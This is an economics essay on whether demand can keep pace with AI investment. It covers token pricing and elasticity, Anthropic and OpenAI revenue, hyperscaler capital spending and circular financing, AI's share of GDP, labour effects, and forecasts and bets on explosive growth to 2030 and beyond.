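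Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models through one interface. Sellers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Over two years, the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000. But the average price customers paid per token barely changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Sellers encouraged this by launching new models at about the same prices as their predecessors. Anthropic, for instance, charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

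So developers could have had the full thousandfold fall in price if they had been content with 2023 quality, but most wanted better. Open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, yet they supplied only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025.

Some uses of AI need less quality than others. Developers using AI for search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while those using it for translation paid $0.17. If an old model already translates well enough, a better one is worth little extra. Sellers in such markets can increase revenue only by selling more tokens.

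The price elasticity determines how many more tokens they would sell. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from open models, which several companies host at different prices. Using about 32,500 observations, they compared daily use of the same model across hosts as prices changed, allowing for lasting differences between hosts. Their preferred estimate is 1.11, which means a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so they can't rule out a fall in revenue.

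The estimate also overstates how much the whole market would respond. Suppose ten companies host a model, one cuts its price by 10%, and two thirds of its new business comes from the other nine. If all ten made the same cut, each would gain only the remaining third, about 4% more use, and each company's revenue would fall by about 6%. This is why Demirer and colleagues doubt that price cuts raise total spending on AI in the short run. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are.

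They leave room for a larger response over several years, since companies may take a long time to find uses for AI. Korinek and McKelvey give some idea of how large it could be. The price per token at a fixed level of ability falls about 35-fold a year, but answers also become about 2.2 times as long each year, so they estimate that the effective price falls about 16-fold. US spending on computing rose about 2.4-fold in 2025. Multiplying that increase by the fall in the effective price gives a 39-fold rise in the output that users receive from AI.

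If lower prices alone had caused that rise, the elasticity would be about 1.3. The true figure is probably lower, because better models and new users also raised demand. Korinek and McKelvey's spending figure is an estimate of what the computing would cost to rent, and they assume that half of it goes to research and training, which customers don't buy directly.

Customers may now be getting more careful about what they spend on AI. Citadel Securities' *Tokenomics* describes a recent fall in an index that combines token prices with the mix of models people use, and suggests that some users are switching to cheaper models for work that doesn't need the best one. According to the investor's blog post *There's not enough AI* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% at the end of July. Customers would have to use five times as much of it for OpenAI to earn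 the same revenue from that model.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts its revenue for all of 2025 at $4.59 billion. By the company's own measure, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

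Revenue has also grown faster than the cost of computing. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent a little over four times as much on computing and infrastructure as it had a year earlier, while its revenue was 13 times as high. It spent about 57 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.70. If falling prices were destroying the revenue from AI, one would expect that figure to have risen.

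Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, though, from about 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, points out that the company also returned to an operating loss. That loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic's much larger net loss of $104 billion over nine months comes mostly from an accounting adjustment related to its financing.

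OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own target, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI calculates this figure by combining revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so it isn't a normal accounting figure (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, Hindustan Times, 2026, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal).

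Consumers and companies both increased their spending by less than OpenAI had expected. The timing of the plateau suggests a problem with the product, though it could instead mean that customers have bought about as much AI as they want at current prices. Sales surged after OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September and stalled after GPT-6.2, which many users disliked. Forlini also reports that Google's newest model has been taking market share. This fits the OpenRouter data, in which customers pay the old price for a better model. When a new model isn't clearly better, they have less reason to spend more.

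Nobody can yet say whether the whole market slowed. Total spending may have kept rising if OpenAI's customers went to its rivals, but Anthropic's published accounts stop at the end of September, before most of OpenAI's flat period.

At their latest rates, the two companies together take in about $118 billion a year worldwide, still equivalent to less than 0.4% of US GDP. Much of this revenue isn't counted directly in GDP, because statisticians treat services that a business uses up in making its own product, including AI subscriptions, as intermediate inputs rather than final output.

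### What the investment has to earn

The money going into AI infrastructure is much larger. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company filings and forecasts:

| Year | Capital spending of the five firms | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
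| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

These are worldwide totals that include some warehouses and offices, so the percentages are approximate. For comparison, US telecoms investment reached about 1.5% of GDP at its peak in the late 1990s. No company has published formal guidance for 2027. Wachter and Wachter based their estimate for that year on contracts, leases and other disclosures.

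They warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. To work out what the firms must be expecting, they start with the capital that the five owned before the boom, about $620 billion. They assume that a quarter of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year and that investors want a 15% return, so each dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year.

Wachter and Wachter then calculate the jump in productivity that would justify about $2.45 trillion of spending between 2024 and 2027. They find that AI capital has to become valuable enough for the firms to want 2.7 times as much of it. Replacing worn-out equipment in the first year costs $155 billion, raising the stock from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion costs about $1,050 billion, and replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years costs about $1,250 billion in total.

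At 40 cents on the dollar, the required earnings rise from about $250 billion a year to about $670 billion, an increase of $420 billion. If OpenAI and Anthropic paid all their current revenue to the five firms, it would cover a little more than a quarter of that increase. This comparison leaves out the money the firms earn from AI through advertising, office software and other cloud customers, but it gives a sense of how much customers' payments still have to grow.

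This method shows only what managers would have to believe for their spending to make sense. Wachter and Wachter accept that managers could be caught up in a bubble, or that each firm could be investing as if it will win a race only one can win. They therefore repeated the calculation for each firm, which gives increases from twofold at Amazon to sixfold at Oracle. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) also considers such races. In its model of competing firms, the sector's total payoff after costs shrinks as spending rises, and it can turn negative if AI disappoints.

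AI firms are borrowing more because their capital spending has outrun their earnings. They raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). Optimists expect borrowing like this to turn saving into spending. It is doing so now, and will continue to as long as lenders expect to be repaid.

### Money that goes round in a circle

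Repayment depends heavily on a few customers. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing, with $70 billion due within a year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year in revenue, so the payments due within a year would use up all of it. OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue.

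Both companies need either much more revenue or more money from investors, some of whom are also their suppliers. The BIS calls it circular financing when a chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI company that commits to buying its chips or computing power.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab uses the money to rent $10 billion of computing from the cloud company. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and owns part of the lab, but no outside customer has paid anything. The deal was a sensible way to finance growth if the lab later earns $12 billion from its own customers, but if the lab earns only $2 billion, the cloud company's revenue was mostly its own money coming back.

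Amazon, for example, invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic made Amazon's cloud service its main partner for training models. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amazon will spend $285 billion in 2027, based partly on promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to use Amazon's chips. So the estimate already assumes that the two labs will be able to pay.

The BIS counted multi-year commitments that companies had announced by April 2026. It found that such commitments, together with data centres that outside developers build and lease to the companies, account for a "sizeable share" of the sector's financing and expected revenue. The companies seldom disclose the full terms, and lenders may have accepted the same asset as security more than once.

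Circular financing doesn't create fake GDP, because statisticians leave share purchases out of GDP and the data centres that companies build with the money are real output. The danger is that the accounts make it hard to see how much final customers are paying, and so how long construction could continue without new investors. Anthropic has raised $81 billion from its share sale, enough to cover a little more than one year of its commitments at next year's level.

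### Value that nobody pays for

People also get a lot of use out of AI for free. Stanford researchers estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion of value from generative AI in 2024, while the companies earned about $7 billion in US revenue, according to the blog post *What AI is actually worth*. By April 2026 the researchers had raised their estimate to $172 billion. The post argues that these figures are five to ten times too high, judging by what people do when offered AI for money, which would reduce the $172 billion to $17–34 billion.

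Surveys can easily overstate what a chatbot is worth to its users. Someone who says that she would want $100 to give one up for a month may still refuse to pay $20 for it, especially if a similar one is free. Subscription revenue understates the value, because a free service can be worth something to people who would never pay for it. The true value is probably between the two.

Either way, the missing amount is small compared with what explosive growth would require. The Stanford researchers' full $172 billion equals about 0.6% of US GDP. Even if the whole $75 billion increase had come in one year, counting it would have raised that year's growth by about a quarter of a percentage point.

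Korinek and McKelvey approach the measurement problem from the production side, which lets them include free use. They imagine that every data centre and AI lab sits on an island of its own. The island sells AI services to the mainland, invests in better models, and imports electricity and workers. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports:

| Part of US AI GDP in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
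|---|---|
| Research and training of models | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Workers in AI services and data centres | −11.3 |
| Total | 250.7 |

The total is about 0.8% of US GDP, roughly the revenue of American passenger airlines. In 2023 the total was $42 billion. Korinek and McKelvey didn't observe the revenue from AI services but assumed it was 1.5 times the cost of the computing that runs the models.

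Adjusting for falling prices gives a very different result. At 2023 prices, the island's 2025 output would be worth $31 trillion, slightly more than US GDP. But people would have bought far less AI at those prices. They use it for minor tasks because it costs almost nothing. The $31 trillion figure is a reasonable measure of how much the technology can produce but a very poor measure of what its output is worth to buyers.

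Korinek and McKelvey estimate how much of this could be missing from official growth figures. If all the improvements in AI had passed straight into final products, US growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They present these as upper bounds and don't claim that current statistics are far wrong. They compare AI to semiconductors, whose share of GDP stayed modest for decades as chips got cheaper.

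They think the pattern could end if AI becomes a close substitute for workers. Customers would then compare its price with a human wage instead of the price of last year's model, and prices might stop falling so fast. A company that can charge $20,000 a year for work that used to cost $60,000 would record that revenue in its accounts. This would ease the payment problem, but the customers' employees would lose the $60,000, so the strain would move to household income.

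### Jobs and pay

The data so far show slightly weaker hiring in jobs exposed to AI and no large loss of income. Aldasoro and colleagues compared US industries by their exposure to AI and found that employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in highly exposed industries than in the others up to the third quarter of 2025. Their text starts the comparison in the third quarter of 2023, but their chart starts a year later, so the gap may have opened over two years or one.

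The measure of an industry's exposure to AI is the share of data scientists among its workers. This probably picks out technology and finance companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and might have slowed their hiring anyway. It may also miss industries such as customer service, which employ few data scientists even though AI can do much of the work.

The same study found a similar gap between countries. Unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in countries that scored high on an International Monetary Fund index of readiness for AI, and stayed flat in the others. The index measures a country's general ability to adopt and benefit from AI. High-scoring countries tend to be rich, so something else that happened in rich countries could explain the difference.

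Companies have so far automated much less than they say they plan to. Aldasoro and colleagues used a language model to read transcripts of recent calls with investors, and found that nearly 80% of firms indicated they planned to automate more of their production. Yet they found only limited displacement of workers, mainly in places such as call centres. Many firms are still experimenting, and in several countries employers are neither hiring nor firing much.

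As a rough estimate, if the exposed industries employ half of all workers and AI caused the whole 0.8-point gap, the loss is 0.4% of jobs. With a labour share of 56%, workers would have lost about 0.22% of national income. If owners received all of it and spent 20 cents of each extra dollar where workers would have spent 90, consumption would fall by about 0.16% of GDP. US spending on data centres alone is about 0.8% of GDP, five times as much. Lower pay for people who kept their jobs would reduce consumption further, but it would have to be quite widespread for the total fall to match data-centre spending.

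The income from AI goes to a small group, as in the models of weak spending. Anthropic's revenue was more than $6.6 million per employee in the year to September. Most of that money goes to cloud companies, and from them to chip makers and builders. In South Korea, which makes many of the memory chips, five firms earned 43% of export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier.

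Rising share prices have spread some of the gains to households that own stocks. The BIS reports that the value of Americans' shares has more than doubled relative to their income since 2010, and AI firms grew from 24% to 40% of the US stock market between 2022 and 2025. Richer households own most of these shares, so more of the country's consumption now depends on people whose wealth rises and falls with the AI industry. The standard estimate is that consumption changes by about two cents for each dollar change in stock market wealth. A $10 trillion fall in share prices would therefore cut spending by $200 billion a year, which is about 0.6% of GDP and nearly four times the loss from the jobs calculation above.

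### Looking for a demand shortfall

If total spending were already too low, sellers would struggle to raise prices, factories and data centres would stand idle, and central banks would cut interest rates to encourage borrowing. None of these signs is clearly present, although a war has made some of them hard to interpret.

Token prices have fallen enormously while use has risen. If demand were weak, both would fall. The inputs needed to make AI have become more expensive. Aldasoro and colleagues find that US export prices for goods closely tied to AI rose sharply in two years, while those of other goods fell or stayed about the same. Computing capacity is scarce too. *There's not enough AI* notes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would spend $220 billion this year and still be unable to meet demand. The BIS reports shortages of electricity, advanced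 chips and power grid equipment.

Shortages can lead to gluts. A company that fears being left without chips signs a long contract for more than it needs today, and so do its competitors. The BIS warns that they would be stuck with these contracts if demand disappoints. Railways in the 1840s and telecoms in the 1990s were also useful technologies, but they attracted more capital than customers could repay, and the collapse in investment caused recessions.

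Interest rates are less informative. Investors expected central banks to raise them in 2026, but mainly because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had pushed up energy prices. In his Bank of England lecture *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) describes two opposite effects of AI on the natural interest rate. Companies that want to build data centres push it up, while workers who fear for their jobs save more and push it down, so an unchanged rate could hide both effects. In the BIS scenarios, the rate rises at first even when the economy is heading for a demand bottleneck, so a rise today would not rule one out.

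Weakness outside AI is the most worrying sign. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that US companies' investment in equipment would have fallen in late 2025 without AI spending. The BIS reports that in Europe, investment made up for sluggish consumption by households that lacked confidence. These weaknesses could be ordinary effects of tariffs or earlier high interest rates, but AI investment is making them harder to see.

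Estimates of how much this investment adds to growth differ. The BIS cites estimates that it added about one percentage point to US growth in 2025. The figures in Wachter and Wachter come to a little over 0.4 points for the year to the fourth quarter. Part of the difference may be that the US imports many of its chips, and imports don't count towards its GDP.

Whatever its exact size, AI investment's contribution to growth depends on that investment continuing to rise. The five firms plan to spend about $374 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to about 1.2% of US GDP before subtracting imports. If they spent $755 billion in 2027, the same as planned for 2026, that spending would add nothing to growth that year. Households and other companies would then have to provide all of the increase in spending.

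## Forecasts, scenarios and bets on growth

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) collects forecasts that AI could add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Few of the forecasters say who would buy the output, so readers have to work out what each forecast assumes.

### How much richer in 15 years?

Imas and Ben Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, think people accept high growth rates too easily because the rates sound small. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they suggest first asking how much richer everyone will be in 15 years, and then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6% a year, and after another 15 years at that rate it is a hundred times its original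 size.

Growth would also take time to speed up. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten for the economy to double in 15 years.

Moll and Imas collect several predictions from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* says the decade ahead could bring growth of 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. If each pace lasted for 15 years, it would give:

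| Annual growth | Who has suggested it | Size of the economy after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | recent US trend | 1.3 |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas's baseline | 1.8–2.1 |
| 10–15% | Amodei | 4–8 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 51 |
| 100% | Douglas | about 33,000 |

Amodei was more cautious than the table suggests. e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko* quotes him as saying there is no scientific way to calculate such numbers.

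Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly. They suspect that people in the industry see rapid change around them and assume the rest of the economy will follow. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth theory.

### What would all have to go right

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace workers. In practice, they argue, double-digit growth needs all of the following:

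1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, instead of moving their money to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber attacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

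Two of the conditions in this list concern buyers. Condition 2, which is about what they spend their money on, failed in the earlier two-good economy with σ at 0.5, where growth dropped to 1.6% without any shortage of income.

Condition 3 is about total spending. Buyers need enough income, which they lose in Imas's formula when wages collapse, and firms need a reason to invest in new capacity. If capital stays worth 2.5 years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, the economy must invest about 24% of its output to grow 4.5% a year and 50% to grow 15%. At 15% growth, firms would have to invest that much every year and keep expecting to sell what the new capacity produced.

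The two requirements also depend on each other, as Imas's investment example showed. When a firm buys a machine, the machine's maker earns income, so investment creates some of the sales that justify it.

### Money on the table

Moll has staked $40,000 on his view, under terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level as of a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statisticians later define it differently.

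The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each put up $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At 4-to-1 odds, a bettor breaks even by winning one time in five, which implies a 20% chance of fast growth. The bet shows only that MacAskill probably thinks the chance is higher and Moll probably thinks it is lower. If the five conditions above were equally likely and all necessary, each would need about a 72% chance, given the others, for the bet to be fair.

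Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but regards the disagreement as genuine.

The bet tests the 4–5% baseline only loosely. If US income per person grew by 10% a year from now until 2033, Moll would win even though his baseline would be badly wrong. The bet also doesn't test whether households can absorb the output, since the fast-growth side could win through a surge in machine-building alone.

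GDP may also be a poor measure of what people care about here. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that although countries with higher GDP are generally better places to live, we can infer little from this when comparing two possible technological futures. He thinks we should often hope for the future in which GDP grows more slowly.

An older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders partly deals with this problem. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if, by January 2043, either world output or world energy consumption in a single year is more than 30% above its previous annual peak. He could therefore win through energy use even if statisticians failed to measure the growth. The stakes are shares in a fund that tracks the US stock market, $4,000 worth against $1,000 worth at 2023 prices. This matters because a fixed sum would mean less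 to Barnett in the much richer world he would be living in if he won. The economist Bryan Caplan has made a similar bet with Barnett.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute run to 2030. Their model divides the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, that either a person or a machine can do. The modeller chooses how many tasks AI can affect, how often firms use it for them, how much it saves, and how often it replaces the worker instead of helping.

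In the "substantial" scenario, at the start of 2030, AI can affect 30% of the work people do, and firms use it in 40% of those cases, or 12% of all the work people do. It cuts the cost of that 12% by a little over a third. Since labour is 60% of all costs, productivity rises by about 3%. GDP rises by more than this because firms also add machines. Some of the office workers whom AI replaces have to look for other kinds of job and are unemployed while they do.

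Kshirsagar (2026), in *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?*, converts the scenarios into 2025 dollars. The table combines his figures with the growth and job numbers:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Extra income for owners of capital | $0.42 trillion | $2.54 trillion | $10.92 trillion |
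| Extra income for workers | $0.12 trillion | $0.28 trillion | $0.10 trillion |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Jobs | unemployment up 0.1 points | office and professional employment down 4% | 12% unemployment, 18% among office and professional workers |

The model assumes that all output is sold. It divides GDP among consumption, investment and research, and Korinek and colleagues explain in a footnote that they don't need to specify how much goes to consumption and investment. They acknowledge that, because of how they treat prices, job losses in the model cannot cause further job losses by reducing spending. The 12% unemployment in the extreme scenario comes entirely from wages that adjust slowly and the time people need to find new work, and weak spending would add to it.

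On Kshirsagar's figures, output would rise by $10.9 trillion in the extreme scenario. If workers spent 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents, as in Imas's example, household consumption would rise by about $2.3 trillion. Firms, governments and foreigners would have to buy the other $8.6 trillion, or roughly 19% of GDP.

The model's equations imply that firms would want about 56% more capital in 2030 than they would without AI. The paper values the capital stock at 3.5 years of output, which makes the increase roughly $65 trillion of machines, buildings and data centres. Building it over four years would cost about $16 trillion a year, nearly half of what the US economy would produce without AI. By comparison, the five largest AI investors may spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027.

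So on its own assumptions, the extreme scenario would run short of savings and builders long before it ran short of buyers. Korinek and colleagues allow for some foreign funding, but the amount needed is large even for the whole world. Lower investment would also mean lower growth, so I would treat 15.4% as an upper limit on growth by 2030 under these assumptions about AI.

The scenario weakens one of Moll and Imas's conditions because it suggests that double-digit growth doesn't need explosive progress in technology, at least for a year or so. Growth reaches 15.4% even though automated research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which would push growth up.

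The extreme scenario happens to put growth almost exactly at the threshold in Moll's bet. If the population grew by 0.33% a year, as the labour force does in the model, GDP growth of 15.4% would mean growth of 15.0% per person.

### What economists expect when asked

The most detailed survey is Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents read three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In the rapid one, it outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks.

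In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. The usual official and private forecasts are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

A median of 2.5% doesn't rule out a belief in explosive growth. Someone who saw a 14% chance of 30% growth and otherwise expected 2% could give a median close to 2%, although her mean forecast would be 5.9%. The forecasts for the rapid scenario are more informative, because respondents had to assume very capable AI. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that even in that scenario, only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year.

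Technologists and economists disagree mainly about how an economy responds to powerful AI. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that they begin from different beliefs about the world, and notes that they stay far apart even with an incentive to agree. They also mean very different things by the same words. In Platypus Economics' *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, Justin Wolfers says that everyone at AI conferences expects a revolution. Some technologists mean growth of 10% a year for a decade, or even 50% a year, while economists would be thrilled by a rise from 2% to 3%.

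Survey forecasts also depend on how the questions are asked. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario, with growth above 5% in 2030. Members of the public in Karger's survey forecast GDP growth directly, and their figure was 2.5%. The samples differ, but part of the gap probably exists because people forecasting GDP directly allow for obstacles that the model leaves out.

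Weak spending could be one of those obstacles, but nobody can tell from a single GDP number. A panel question from the Kent Clark Center has the same drawback. It asked leading economists whether AI would make income per person grow substantially faster in the US and Western Europe within ten years, without defining "substantially". James Stock of Harvard came close to the demand problem when he commented that his answer referred to national income, which includes company profits, and that he was less sure personal income would rise.

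*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects many of the published forecasts in a table. The table covers the predicted effects on growth, the labour share, employment, computing and consumer surplus, but not total spending. All the forecasts are positive. Imas read the economics papers behind them and found no discussion of a collapse in demand, so their agreement that output will rise is not evidence that spending would be sufficient to buy it.

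### The best reply from believers in explosive growth

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas and Trammell discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely, and what would happen if some people or AIs valued wealth for its own sake. The strongest reply to the demand objection combines these ideas with the growth models described earlier.

If machines can do all the work and build more machines, an economy growing by 30% a year offers investors a return of roughly 30%. Demand can fall short for long only if firms don't want to borrow what others save, even when interest rates are near zero. But a firm that expects to earn 30% on a machine will borrow at 5% or 10%, so the central bank would have plenty of room to cut rates. In the BIS's transformative scenario, the natural interest rate rises for this reason.

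Concentrated income then speeds up growth, because the owners' savings pay for the next machines. Owners who value wealth for its own sake never need to spend it on consumption, so consumers could buy only a small share of output for a long time without leaving goods unsold.

I think this reply refutes the claim that an explosion would stop itself as soon as workers lost their incomes. But it assumes the high return that it uses to explain the investment. A machine earns 30% only if somebody buys what it makes, and the buyers would mostly be other investors with the same expectations. If half of output were investment and investors cut their spending by a fifth, total spending would fall by a tenth before any effect on incomes. The reply shows that an explosion could keep going once investors believed in it, and that a loss of confidence would be very damaging.

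### Which forecasts the data will test first

Companies' spending is also a kind of forecast, and far more money depends on it than on any bet. By Wachter and Wachter's method, the five largest AI investors need to earn about $420 billion more a year. In Anthropic's modest scenario, all owners of capital in the US gain about that much in 2030. In the substantial scenario, the five firms would need a sixth of what owners gain. The comparison is rough because some of the firms' earnings come from abroad. Still, their managers seem to be planning for something better than the modest scenario, though they could be wrong.

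Elon Musk's latest prediction has the earliest deadline. The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reports his September 2026 guess that US growth will rise from 2% to 4% in 2027. The official figure will be available in early 2028. Cathie Wood of the investment firm ARK has predicted double-digit growth, citing a 25-fold rise in AI token use in a year. Her prediction is harder to test because Huxiu reports no date for it. The same commentary says her firm's model adds productivity growth of 5–7% to labour force growth of about 1%, which comes to 6–8%, still below double digits.

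US growth is well below 4%. Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it at 1.75% a year in the first half of 2026, with consumer spending up 1.8%, even though business spending on technology was growing at double-digit rates. Consumer spending is about 68% of US GDP, so if it kept growing by 1.8%, the rest of GDP would have to grow by almost 9% for Musk to be right. If AI investment in 2027 matches Wachter and Wachter's estimate, it would add at most one percentage point to growth, before subtracting imported chips.

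If growth reached 4%, the split between consumption and investment would be more informative than the total. Growth almost entirely from data centres would fit the early stage of either an explosion or the BIS's demand bottleneck.

Growth near 2% in 2027 would refute Musk's forecast but would hardly count against Anthropic's extreme scenario, because almost all of the divergence between the three scenarios comes after that year. Growth in 2030 should distinguish them, and the first estimates of it will appear early in 2031. MacAskill's side could win its bet as soon as one quarter qualifies, but Moll can't win until early 2034.
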